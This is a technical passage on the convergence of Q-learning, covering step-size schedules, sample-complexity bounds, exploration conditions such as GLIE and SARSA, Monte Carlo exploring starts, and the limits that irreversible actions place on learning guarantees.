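The rest of Tsitsiklis's proof works much like value iteration. Suppose that from some time on, every entry stays within D of Q*. The contraction property then guarantees that every entry of TQ is within γD. Each update moves an entry toward a target that is within γD of its optimal value, apart from the noise. To bound the entry's error, define a number Y that starts at D and follows the same schedule:

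new Y = (1 − α) Y + α γD

The error is then at most Y + |W|, with W restarted from 0 at the beginning of the round. Y tends to γD because the weight on the old bound D is the product of all the factors (1 − α), which tends to 0 when the step sizes add up to infinity. W also tends to 0, so if the round starts late enough, |W| never exceeds a small fraction ε of γD. Once Y has fallen to within εγD of γD, every entry is within γ(1 + 2ε)D of Q* and stays there. We choose ε so that γ(1 + 2ε) is below 1, and the next round starts from this smaller bound.

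At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, each round multiplies the bound by 0.918, so it falls from 20 to below 0.1 in 62 rounds. Value iteration needs about 50 sweeps for the same reduction. Each sweep takes a fixed amount of computation, but a round lasts until old errors have faded and the noise has settled, and the proof gives no upper limit on how long that takes.

If the step sizes have a finite sum, the old bound never fades completely. For example, with step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and a table that starts at zero, the entry for work in room B rises to about 1.3 and stops there, although its true value is 20 and the samples have no noise.

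A round ends only when every entry has come within the new bound. If the table has finitely many entries, the next round can begin once the last of them has done so. With infinitely many, each entry may eventually come within the bound without there ever being a time by which all of them have. If the agent updates one entry at a time, infinitely many entries have still not been updated after any finite number of steps.

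Without contraction, the rounds make no progress. If γ is 1 in the two-room example, each update adds 2α to the entry for room B, and the entry grows without bound because the step sizes sum to infinity. Processes that are certain to terminate don't need discounting, but the proof must then measure the error differently. The argument also assumes that T, and therefore Q*, is the same in every round, so rewards and transition probabilities must not change.

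Belomestny and colleagues shorten the argument for the case where every entry gets a new sample at every step. Let L be the limit superior of the error, meaning the largest error that keeps recurring however long one waits. The reasoning for a single round gives L ≤ γL, and since γ is below 1, L must be 0.

### What the new proof allowed

Tsitsiklis replaced the limit on the size of rewards with a limit on their variance, so the theorem also covers unbounded rewards, such as normally distributed ones. It also lets the choice of action depend on past experience, which matters more for learning agents. According to Tsitsiklis, the proof by Watkins and Dayan tacitly assumed a schedule of updates fixed in advance. That would exclude an agent that uses its current table to decide what to try next, which is how people usually run Q-learning. The card game doesn't require a fixed schedule, since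 Regehr and Ayoub's version of it also allows choices that depend on the past. With either proof, a separate argument must show that a given exploration scheme tries every pair infinitely often.

As with value iteration on several processors, the proof also allows processors to use outdated values, as long as they eventually stop using each one. The delay doesn't need a fixed upper limit. In the argument above, the bound drops only after the processors have stopped using values from before the current round.

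### What a computer has checked

Zhang's proof in Lean avoids the problem of the largest error in another way, by measuring the error with a p-norm, which raises the absolute errors to the power p, adds them up and takes the pth root. At p = 2 this is ordinary distance, and as p grows it approaches the largest error while remaining smooth. For large enough p, it is close enough to the largest error that an average update reduces it, and smooth enough for a standard theorem on noisy processes, by Robbins and Siegmund, to apply. The p required depends on the size of the table, γ and how often the agent visits each pair. For three pairs visited equally often and γ = 0.9, p = 33 is enough.

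Lean has checked two versions of the theorem, both for a reward that is a fixed function of state and action. One assumes independent samples, all drawn from the same distribution, and accepts any step sizes that satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions. The other is closer to practice, since its samples come from one unbroken run of an agent. It has stricter conditions:

- The behavior policy never changes.
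- The agent can get from every state-action pair to every other, and its returns to a pair do not follow a fixed period.
- The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1.

The original two-room example violates the second condition because room B has no exit. In the third condition, t counts all steps the agent has taken, whereas the classical proofs often keep a separate count for each state-action pair. Zhang follows common practice in using a single count, but this makes the proof harder because one must show that the step sizes add up to infinity over the visits to each pair.

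Consecutive samples in one run also depend on each other, since each step starts in the state where the previous one ended. Zhang therefore groups the steps into blocks long enough for the agent's position to become nearly independent of where the block began, but short enough that the table hardly changes within a block. This technique causes the lower limit of 2/3, which Zhang describes as an artifact of the method. The case ν = 1 has been proved on paper, but nobody had formalized the proof when Zhang wrote.

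The checked theorem is narrower than Tsitsiklis's because it doesn't cover random rewards or an agent whose exploration depends on its Q-table. Zhang expects that supporting a changing behavior policy would require major additions to the framework.

### Which step needs which assumption

The assumptions are sufficient for convergence but not always necessary. For example, Q-learning converges with a constant step size when there is no noise. The last column therefore lists what can go wrong when an assumption fails.

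| Assumption | Place in the proof | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite table | All entries complete a round by some common time | Some entries always lag behind, so the largest error may never fall |
| Step sizes of each entry add up to infinity (includes infinite visitation) | Old errors lose all their weight | Learning stops early, as when room B ends up at 1.3 instead of 20 |
| Squares of the step sizes have a finite sum | The accumulated noise W tends to 0 | Entries fluctuate forever and the greedy action may keep switching |
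| Noise has mean 0 given the past | The average target is the exact Bellman update | The table converges to wrong values, such as 18 for a door worth 9.9 |
| Rewards have bounded variance | Later noise has a vanishing total variance | Rare, enormous rewards keep disrupting the entries |
| Contraction | Each round ends with a smaller bound | Entries can grow without limit, as in room B at γ = 1 |
| Fixed rewards and transition probabilities | Every round has the same target, Q* | The target moves while the table is approaching it |

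## How should step sizes shrink, and how long does Q-learning take?

The Robbins-Monro conditions on step sizes help guarantee that Q-learning converges, but they reveal very little about how long it takes. Step sizes of 1/n and 1/(1 + n/10) both satisfy the conditions, so the convergence theorem covers both. In an MDP with one state and one action, at γ = 0.9, the first schedule needs about 5 billion updates to reduce the error to a tenth of its initial size, while the second needs 90.

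### One entry with noisy samples

Suppose an action ends the process and gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Its true value is 1, and no other entry in the Q-table affects its estimate, so Q-learning only has to estimate the average reward. After n updates, the estimate is a weighted average of its initial value and the n sampled rewards, with weights that depend on the step sizes.

If the step sizes have a finite sum, early values never lose all their weight. With step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the initial value keeps a weight of at least 1/2 and the first sample a weight of at least 1/6, so the entry settles at a number that depends partly on the first few random samples.

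A constant step size, by contrast, gives too much weight to recent samples. At 0.1, the entry stays about as noisy as an average of 19 samples, with a standard deviation of 0.23. After 10,000 updates, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 with step sizes of 1/n and to about 0.035 with step sizes of 1/n^0.65.

Step sizes of 1/n^ω meet both conditions if ω is above 1/2 and at most 1. In tabular Q-learning with bounded rewards, the expected error also tends to 0 when ω is above 0 and at most 1/2, even though the squared step sizes then add up to infinity. This follows from error bounds that Wainwright (2019) proved for every ω between 0 and 1 in *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators*.

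For this single entry, 1/n is the best schedule because it produces the plain average, which has the lowest variance of any weighting of equally noisy samples.

### Why plain averaging is slow in Q-learning

Most Q-learning samples have the form r + γ max_b Q(s′,b), so they depend on the table at the time of the update. Early samples contain the table's early errors, and step sizes of 1/n give them as much weight as recent ones.

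Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, isolated this effect in an MDP with one state, one action and a reward of 0. The true value is 0, and the entry starts at 1. There is no noise, and each update gives

new Q = (1 − α) Q + αγQ = (1 − α(1 − γ)) Q

With step sizes of 1/n, the error after n updates is the product of 1 − (1 − γ)/k for k from 1 to n, which falls like n^−(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 that is n^−0.1, so halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many updates. The error reaches 0.5 after about 530 updates, 0.25 after about 540,000 and 0.1 after about 5 billion.

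Wainwright's remedy is to rescale the step size to 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n). The factor for the nth update is then

1 − α(1 − γ) = (1 + (1 − γ)(n − 1)) / (1 + (1 − γ)n)

Each numerator cancels the previous denominator, so the error after n updates is exactly 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n). It falls in proportion to 1/n for every γ.

The following table gives the number of updates that reduce the error from 1 to 0.1 in this example:

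| Step size at the nth update | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 5 billion | about 6 × 10^99 |
| 1/n^0.65 | 500 | 290,000 |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) | 90 | 900 |
| 0.1 | 230 | 2,300 |

Without noise, a step size of 1 also works and would need only 22 updates at γ = 0.9. The example shows how slowly a schedule removes old errors, but not how well it averages out noise.

The slow rate is not peculiar to a single state. Szepesvari (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, analyzed step sizes of 1/n, counted separately for each pair, when the pairs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. For γ above 1/2, the error after t steps is eventually at most of order

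1/t^(R(1−γ)), where R is the frequency of the rarest pair divided by that of the most common one

With one state and one action, R is 1 and the error falls at exactly this rate. If the agent tries one pair twice as often as another, R is 1/2 or less. At γ = 0.9 the exponent is then at most 0.05, and the bound halves only when the number of steps grows about a millionfold. Szepesvari notes that the bound isn't tight, so actual learning may be faster. He adds that an agent learns faster than Q-learning if it estimates the transition probabilities and rewards by averaging, then plans with those estimates. In Even-Dar and Mansour's example, such an agent needs one sample. It sees a reward of 0 and a return to the same state, and solving the Bellman equation gives a value of 0.

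### Upper bounds and the covering time

Even-Dar and Mansour also proved how many samples are enough. For step sizes of 1/n their bound grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), and the one-state example shows that this is unavoidable. For step sizes of 1/n^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1, it grows only polynomially. If a simulator supplies a fresh sample for every state-action pair in every round, then up to constants and logarithms an accuracy of ε in every entry takes

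(1/((1 − γ)^4 ε²))^(1/ω) + (1/(1 − γ))^(1/(1−ω)) rounds

The first term is the time needed to average out the noise, and it is smallest when ω is close to 1. The second is the time needed to remove the initial error, and it grows without bound as ω approaches 1. For large 1/(1 − γ), the best compromise is ω = 0.8, where both terms grow with the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ).

Their experiments used MDPs with 100 states and γ = 0.7, and the error after 10^8 steps was smallest when ω was about 0.85. The one-state example suggests why the best ω was below 1 even after so many steps. At γ = 0.7, a million updates with step sizes of 1/n leave 1.2 percent of the initial error, while step sizes of 1/n^0.85 leave less than a millionth of it.

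An agent without a simulator has to reach each state-action pair by acting. Even-Dar and Mansour measure how long this takes by the covering time L, the number of steps that gives the agent at least a 1/2 probability of trying every pair, wherever it starts. Suppose an agent in room A takes the door with probability 1/100 at each choice, and someone returns it to A whenever it leaves. It needs 69 choices for an even chance of trying the door, so L is at least 69. With step sizes of 1/n^ω, their bound on the number of steps Q-learning needs grows faster than the fourth power of L. With step sizes of 1/n, the exponent of L in the bound increases with 1/(1 − γ).

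### What the maximum costs

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, settled how many samples Q-learning needs with a simulator, for rewards between 0 and 1. With |S| states and |A| actions, and at least two actions, the number is

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)^4 ε²), up to logarithmic factors

Wainwright's rescaled step sizes achieve this rate, as does a constant step size of order (1 − γ)³ε². Earlier bounds for these schedules grew with the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ). Li and colleagues also constructed an MDP with four states and at most two actions per state on which neither schedule can achieve a better rate, whatever constant the user chooses.

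Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the number of samples Q-learning needs by 10,000. For the best possible method, the number grows by a factor of only 1,000, because the lower bound for any method grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). Methods that estimate a model from the samples and plan with it reach this bound. Plain Q-learning also reaches it when each state has only one action, so the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from taking the maximum over actions.

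In the critical state of the four-state MDP, the agent has two identical actions. Each pays 1, and then leaves the agent in place with probability p or sends it to a dead end that pays nothing. At γ = 0.9, p is 0.963 and both actions are worth 7.5. The agent loses nothing by picking the wrong one, but the table has a separate entry for each, and the two entries have different errors. (The other two states, one of which pays 1 forever, help the proof deal with step sizes that are too small or too large.)

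Suppose each entry is 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, independently and with equal probability. The larger one is too high with probability 3/4, so the maximum is 0.25 too high on average. This maximum then enters the next samples for both actions and raises both entries, which raises the maximum again. If the spread between the entries stays the same, the process settles when the average entry is too high by

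0.25 × γp/(1 − γp) = 0.25 × 0.867/0.133 ≈ 1.6

Jaakkola and colleagues showed that storing Q-values makes each sample an unbiased estimate of the Bellman update for the current table. That doesn't help here, because the Bellman update takes a maximum over values in that table, which are themselves noisy.

A rough calculation, with constants left out, reproduces the fourth power:

1. In the critical state, the variance of a sample grows like 1/(1 − γ).
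2. With step size α, the two entries therefore typically differ by about √(α/(1 − γ)), and the maximum is too high by a similar amount.
3. Feeding the maximum back into the samples multiplies this bias by about 1/(1 − γ), for a total of √α/(1 − γ)^1.5.
4. To keep the bias below ε, α has to be about (1 − γ)³ε².
5. Losing the initial error takes about 1/(α(1 − γ)) updates, which comes to 1/((1 − γ)^4 ε²).

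With only one action there is no upward bias, and positive and negative errors partly cancel as they feed back. The entry's standard deviation is then about √α/(1 − γ), so α can be larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which speeds up learning by the same factor.

Overestimation doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, because the bias shrinks with the step size and vanishes under the Robbins-Monro conditions. But the bias means the step size must be smaller than the noise alone would require.

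Double Q-learning, a well-known variant with two tables, was designed to reduce the overestimation, but when Li and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that it needs fewer samples than the original. Wainwright proved in *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (2019) that another variant does need fewer. Its sample count grows as the third power of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, up to a logarithmic factor. At the start of each stage, this variant freezes a copy of the table and uses a large batch of samples to estimate the Bellman update of that copy. Later samples in the stage only have to estimate how the update for the current table differs from the update for the copy. This difference has little noise because the current table is close to the copy. *Variance-Reduced Cascade Q-learning* (Boveiri and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2024) reaches the same optimal rate with a further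 variant.

### Learning from a single run

Li and colleagues extended their analysis to an agent that follows a fixed behavior policy in one unbroken run. Let μ be the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on its rarest state-action pair, and let the mixing time be roughly the number of steps after which its position hardly depends on where it started. The number of steps needed is at most, up to logarithms,

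1/(μ(1 − γ)^4 ε²) + (mixing time)/(μ(1 − γ))

The first term is the simulator rate with 1/μ in place of the number of pairs. It is ten times as large for an agent that spends one step in 1,000 on its rarest pair as for one that spends one step in 100. The second term hardly depends on ε, so it matters less as the required accuracy increases. A survey, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), explains the second term as the time Q-learning needs before samples from one run are about as useful as samples from a simulator.

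Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, replaced the second term with a hitting time, the longest average time it takes to get from one pair to another when the run is played backward. This removes the factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the term. It also makes the bound tighter when the agent's movements are nearly periodic. In Peng's example, the agent alternates almost perfectly between two states, each with two identical actions. As the alternation approaches perfect, the mixing time grows without limit, but the hitting time stays at 4. Peng also proved that no choice of step sizes can avoid the hitting-time term in general, since an agent can't learn the value of a pair it has not yet reached. Like Zhang's computer-checked theorem, Peng's bound assumes that the agent can get from every pair to every other.

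The step sizes in these theorems depend on quantities such as μ that a user rarely knows. Peng's method uses half of the available steps to count visits, calculates a constant step size from the count of the rarest pair, and then runs Q-learning from zeros on the other half. This achieves the same rate without knowledge of μ, the hitting time or the target accuracy. But the constants are so large that, at γ = 0.9, the rule gives a step size below 0.1 only after the rarest pair has had more than a billion visits. Bounds like these show how the number of steps needed grows with γ and ε, but they are of little use for predicting that number for a particular problem.

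They also assume a fixed behavior policy. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) and *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) prove convergence rates for agents whose behavior changes with the Q-table. For agents that maximize undiscounted average reward, *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) proves rates using step sizes adapted to each state-action pair.

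### Constant step sizes in practice

Users of Q-learning often keep the step size constant, although this violates the condition that the squared step sizes have a finite sum. Zhang and Xie (2024) show in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* that if the step size is small enough, the probability distribution of the table's entries converges, and the influence of the initial table fades exponentially fast. The entries themselves keep fluctuating around a point close to Q*, and smaller step sizes make the fluctuations smaller.

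Averaging the table over many late updates removes the fluctuations but leaves a bias, because the center of the distribution is slightly off. Zhang and Xie prove that this bias is proportional to the step size, up to smaller terms, when every state has a single best action. Combining two runs with different step sizes can therefore cancel most of it. If the averaged entry for the door is 18.3 with a step size of 0.1 and 18.6 with a step size of 0.2, doubling the first and subtracting the second gives 18.0.

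How fast the initial error fades depends on the greedy policy, which can change during learning. Lee (2026), in *Switching Theory for Q-Learning*, represents the error as a linear system that switches matrices when the greedy policy changes. Lee proves that the worst exponential rate over all sequences of switches equals the worst rate for a single deterministic policy, so switching can't make the worst rate any slower. In Even-Dar and Mansour's example, where there is only one policy, each update multiplies the remaining initial error by 0.99 when the step size is 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

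A user who knows the number of updates N in advance can start with large steps and still finish with small ones. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization* (2026) analyzes step sizes that fall linearly to zero, η(1 − n/N), a schedule common in training large language models. With a simulator and a sufficiently small η, the initial error shrinks exponentially in N, as with constant steps, and the remaining error falls like N^(−1/4). Starting from a step size of 0.1, the one-state example at γ = 0.9 needs about 460 updates to reduce the error to 0.1, twice as many as with a constant step size. The step sizes in any one run have a finite sum, so convergence here means that a run with a larger N ends closer to Q*, which differs from its meaning in the classical theorem. Halving the remaining error takes 16 times as many updates. Raising the factor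 1 − n/N to a higher power brings the rate closer to N^(−1/2), at which halving the error takes only four times as many.

Constant step sizes also let Q-learning adapt faster when the environment changes. Suppose the entry for room B is correct at 20 after 10,000 updates, and the reward there then drops from 2 to 1, so the true value becomes 10. With a constant step size of 0.1, the entry covers half the distance to its new value in 69 updates, whereas with step sizes of 1/n it needs more than 10 million.

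## What does it take to try every action in every state infinitely often?

No step-size schedule can correct the Q-value of an action that the agent has stopped trying in a given state. For this reason, Watkins and Dayan ranked trying every action in every state infinitely often above their other conditions, and thought that any method needed it in a random environment.

Suppose the door in room A opens with an unknown probability p on each try, and a failed try leaves the agent in A with a reward of 0. If p is 0, the best policy is to work, which is worth 10. If p is 0.2, the best policy is to keep trying the door, which is worth about 12.9. Suppose also that a method gives up on the door after 20 failures in a row. When p is 0.2, this happens with probability 0.8^20, or about 1.2 percent, and the agent then works forever without discovering its mistake. Waiting for 100 failures reduces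 the risk to about 2 in 10 billion, but no finite limit reduces it to 0. Any method that might give up on a door that never opens might also give up on one that sometimes does, because either door can produce the same finite run of failures. A method that finds the best policy with probability 1 in both cases therefore has to keep trying the door forever.

The argument depends on randomness, because if the agent knew that the door either always opens or never does, one try would show which. It also depends on requiring a guarantee with probability 1, since a user who accepts a 1 percent risk can stop after 21 failures.

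Infinite visitation requires an environment in which the agent can return to every state, and a behavior policy that keeps trying every action there.

### Getting back to every state

An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other by choosing suitable actions. The agent's movements under a particular policy are irreducible if that policy can take it from any state to any other. A finite MDP is communicating exactly when choosing all actions at random makes the agent's movements irreducible. The two-room example is not communicating, because no action leads from B back to A.

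Suppose an agent starts in room A with a table of zeros and a step size of 0.5. It works until its entry for work is nearly 10, then tries the door. The entry for room B is still 0, so the sample is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 and the door's entry stays at 0. In room B the agent soon learns that work there is worth 20, but Q-learning updates the door's entry only when the agent uses the door, which it never does again. The agent ends up in the better room, but its table is still wrong. A second agent that started in A with the same greedy policy would work there forever, for a value of 10 instead of 18.

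Suppose someone now returns the agent to room A from time to time. With the entry for room B near 20, the second use of the door gives a sample of 18 and raises the door's entry from 0 to 9. The third use raises it to 13.5, above the entry for work. The theorem of Watkins and Dayan allows such restarts, but the program must not record the restart as a result of working in room B, or it will learn the values of a different environment.

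### Exploration that fades but never stops

An ε-greedy policy picks a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. If ε is constant, the agent keeps trying everything, but it also keeps making random choices after its table has become accurate. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, defined a class of behavior policies that avoid this. A policy is GLIE, or greedy in the limit with infinite exploration, if it meets two conditions:

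- In every state that the agent visits infinitely often, it takes every action infinitely often.
- In the limit, it chooses greedy actions with probability 1.

One way to satisfy both is to set ε to c/n on the nth visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. The agent then chooses each of the state's m actions with probability at least c/(mn). These probabilities tend to 0, but their sum over infinitely many visits is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the choices were independent, the Borel-Cantelli lemma would guarantee that the agent chooses each action infinitely often, with probability 1. They are not independent, because each choice changes the table and so affects later choices. Singh and colleagues therefore use an extended version of the lemma, in which each probability may depend on everything that has happened before.

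With ε = c/n², the sum is finite. The agent makes only about 1.64c exploratory choices on average over an endless run, so with probability 1 it stops exploring at some point. Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, give a similar example for learning from separate episodes. If the chance of starting in a certain state-action pair is 1/4 in the first episode, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the probability of never starting there is

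(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2

A positive probability of trying an action at every opportunity is therefore not enough.

Even c/n exploration becomes extremely rare. The sum of 1/n over the first million visits is 14.4, so the agent makes about 14c exploratory choices in a million visits and about 28c in a trillion. With c = 0.5 and two actions, it makes about seven exploratory choices in the first million visits, and about half of those pick the greedy action. Bounds based on a covering time don't apply, because the time needed to try every action keeps growing.

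Such rare exploration also restricts the choice of step sizes. Suppose the step size on the nth visit to a state is 1/n, whichever action the agent takes. An action that stays non-greedy gets a step of 1/n with probability c/(mn), so its steps add up to only 1.64c/m on average. With c = 0.5 and two actions, that total is 0.41, and the action's entry can stay wrong forever even though the agent tries the action infinitely often. If the program instead counts tries separately for each action, the kth try gets a step of 1/k however late it comes, and the sum is infinite, as required.

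Boltzmann exploration, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)), can also be GLIE. β has to grow without limit so that the policy becomes greedy, but slowly enough that every action is still tried infinitely often. Singh and colleagues show that β = ln n / C works, where n is the number of visits to the state and C is the current gap between the state's highest and lowest entries. Each of the m actions then has a probability of at least 1/(mn). For example, if the entries in room A are 18 for the door and 17.2 for work, an agent on its 1,000th visit chooses work with a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

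If a finite MDP is communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other, then an agent following a GLIE policy tries every action in every state infinitely often with probability 1. Since there are finitely many states, the agent must visit at least one of them infinitely often. A GLIE policy tries every action infinitely often in any such state, so with probability 1 the agent also visits every possible next state infinitely often. The same argument applies to those next states, and repeating it covers every state because the MDP is communicating.

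Q-learning with a GLIE policy therefore converges to Q*, and the agent's behavior also becomes optimal, which the original theorem didn't guarantee. But an agent that hardly explores is slow to notice that its environment has changed. Singh and colleagues point out that constant exploration keeps the agent adaptable but prevents its behavior from becoming fully optimal. Even an agent that keeps exploring eventually can't learn much from what it finds if its step sizes shrink to 0.

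More elaborate exploration methods have to meet the same condition. *Variance Driven Exploration* (2026), which presents a method for highly random environments, proves that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, then applies Watkins and Dayan's theorem.

### When exploration changes the best action

A Q-learning sample assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state, even if it then explores instead. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes:

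new Q(s,a) = (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α { r + γ Q(s′,a′) }

SARSA is named after the five items in each update: state, action, reward, state, action. It is on-policy because it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploration, whereas Q-learning is off-policy.

In the two-room example with restarts, suppose half of the agent's choices are random, so that after working in A it works again a quarter of the time and takes the door three quarters of the time. SARSA's value for working in A then settles at about 17.0, compared with 17.2 in Q*. The door is still the better action here, but in other environments the ranking of actions can change.

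Singh and colleagues give an example with three states, two actions (l and r), and γ = 0.9. In state y, an agent that never explores does best to choose r, which has a value of 75.8, compared with 74.9 for l. (The paper's text gives both values for r, but the caption of its diagram shows that 74.9 belongs to l.) Choosing r in y takes the agent through state z, where r is a serious mistake. If half of the agent's actions are exploratory, it makes this mistake often enough that l becomes the better choice in y, with a value of 58.8 compared with 58.6 for r.

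Q-learning would still rank r first, which is correct for an agent that will stop exploring, but SARSA's ranking is correct for one that will keep exploring. The difference here is tiny, but Singh and colleagues note that it can be larger elsewhere, and that a robot using SARSA would tend to avoid places where a random action is dangerous.

For SARSA to converge to Q*, infinite visitation is not enough. Its sample differs from that of Q-learning by

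γ { Q(s′,a′) − max_b Q(s′,b) }

which is 0 whenever the next action is greedy. Under a GLIE policy, the probability of a non-greedy action tends to 0 and the entries stay bounded, so the difference vanishes on average and SARSA converges to Q*. With constant ε-greedy exploration it converges to different values, whose greedy choices are the best available to an agent that must keep exploring at that rate.

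### How little must the environment provide?

Singh and colleagues proved convergence but did not establish how fast it happens. Earlier work on the convergence rate of Q-learning with changing policies usually assumed that every policy the agent might follow visits all states regularly. In *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, Nanda and Chen require only that some policy induces an irreducible Markov chain over the states. The agent never has to follow that policy, so the condition depends only on the environment and is equivalent to the MDP being communicating.

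Their agent chooses a random action with probability ε and otherwise uses Boltzmann exploration at a fixed temperature τ, which corresponds to β = 1/τ. With a constant step size, the mean squared error of the table falls exponentially to a level roughly proportional to the step size. The guaranteed speed depends heavily on how far apart the states are. It contains the factor

(ε / number of actions)^r

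where r is roughly the number of steps that the connecting policy needs to get from any state to any other. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and r = 5, the factor is about 3 in 10 million, and halving ε makes it 32 times smaller. This is a worst case, in which the agent reaches distant states only through a series of lucky random choices.

Nanda and Chen call their assumption necessary, and show this with an environment that has one action per state, a reward of 1 everywhere and γ = 0, so every entry in the table should be 1. If the agent can't reach some state from where it starts, it never updates that state's entry, and any initial error remains. The argument applies to a single run without restarts, and it shows that the assumption is necessary for getting every entry right, which an agent may not need to behave optimally. For example, an agent that starts in room B never learns the values for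 room A, but it doesn't need them.

Pure ε-greedy exploration corresponds to τ = 0, which their result excludes. The proof requires a small change in the table to cause only a small change in behavior. Suppose the entry for the door is 18.0 and the entry for work rises from 17.9 to 18.1. With ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent goes from taking the door 95 percent of the time to 5 percent. With τ = 1, the drop is only from 52 to 48 percent. One term of the error bound grows like 1/τ², so the bound becomes useless as τ approaches 0. Older theorems cover the convergence of ε-greedy agents, but Nanda and Chen knew of no proof of how fast they converge.

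### Why trying everything may not be enough

Q-learning works with almost any pattern of exploration, as long as exploration never ends, because its samples estimate a Bellman update. Monte Carlo control, a form of optimistic policy iteration, is more sensitive to the pattern. After each complete episode, it adds up the discounted rewards that followed each state-action pair, averages these totals with earlier ones and switches to the greedy policy for the new averages. In the version with exploring starts, each episode begins with a randomly chosen state and action, and every pair has some chance of being chosen. If these chances stay above a fixed minimum, every pair is guaranteed to be visited infinitely often.

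Sutton and Barto nevertheless call the convergence of this method "one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning" in their standard textbook. Wang and Ross (2020), in *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm*, proved convergence for tasks in which an optimal policy never returns to a state within an episode, such as blackjack. Delattre and Fournier (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes*, proved convergence without any conditions on the structure of the MDP, but only for γ below 1/2. They studied the first-visit version, which uses the total that follows the first occurrence of each pair in an episode. In their proof, errors shrink by a factor of γ/(1 − γ), which is below 1 only when γ is below 1/2.

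Delattre and Fournier also showed that the proof can't be extended to larger γ. Their main theorem covers a wider family of algorithms, and for γ above 1/2 some of these algorithms fail in an MDP with one state and two actions, which pay 0 and 1. The agent tries both actions infinitely often with suitable step sizes, yet the value of its policy never converges. They stressed that this didn't show that the first-visit method itself fails, and they expected it to converge for larger γ too.

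More recent evidence points the other way. In *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026) first studied a version that updates only the state-action pair at the start of each episode. Their MDP has three states in a cycle, with γ = 0.9. Moving to the next state gives a reward of 1, staying gives 0, and each action ends the episode with probability 0.1. Always moving has a value of about 5.3. One episode in ten starts from a pair chosen uniformly at random, and the current table determines how the others start. From one initial table, 99.6 percent of simulated runs settled at a point where both actions had a value of about 1.6 in every state.

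The cause is an imbalance in the step sizes. While the greedy policy cycles through suboptimal policies, the agent updates "move" more often than "stay", so averaging gives "move" smaller steps. When the greedy policy becomes optimal, the totals for both actions are higher than their entries, so both entries start to rise. The entry for "stay" rises faster because its steps are larger, until it overtakes "move" in some state and the policy becomes suboptimal again. Oliviers and Vinnicombe proved that dividing each step size by the current probability of starting with that action, given the state, restores convergence to the optimal policy.

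They then built a 13-state example for the first-visit version. Most of their 40,000 simulated runs were still stuck near a suboptimal point after a billion steps, and eight runs that began with large visit counts stayed stuck for a trillion steps. This is strong evidence against convergence in general, but not a proof, because every run might still escape eventually.

### Actions that cannot be undone

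A simulator can return an agent to room A as often as the theorem requires. Outside a simulator, an action may destroy the agent, which an MDP represents as a move to a state with zero reward and no exit. The theorem requires every fatal action to be taken infinitely often, so even c/n exploration requires an unlimited number of replacement agents.

Without restarts, no learning method can offer a general guarantee. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell them apart before it chooses, and it cannot undo its choice. Existing guarantees therefore also assume that the agent can recover from every error, that it knows enough in advance to avoid disaster, or that it can get help.

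Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a result that applies beyond finite MDPs. They consider agents that are sure to become optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that some untested behavior would bring more reward. Unless the true environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, any event the agent could bring about will, with probability 1, either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues regard that inability as a severe loss of capacity.

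"Optimal" has a weak meaning in this setting because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, since no policy would do better there. The Q-learning theorem is stricter because it requires correct Q-table entries even for states the agent can no longer reach.

Cohen and colleagues argue that researchers who assume every mistake is reversible may have developed the wrong exploration strategies for dangerous environments. Their result applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, so a designer can avoid it by giving the agent reliable knowledge of the dangers.

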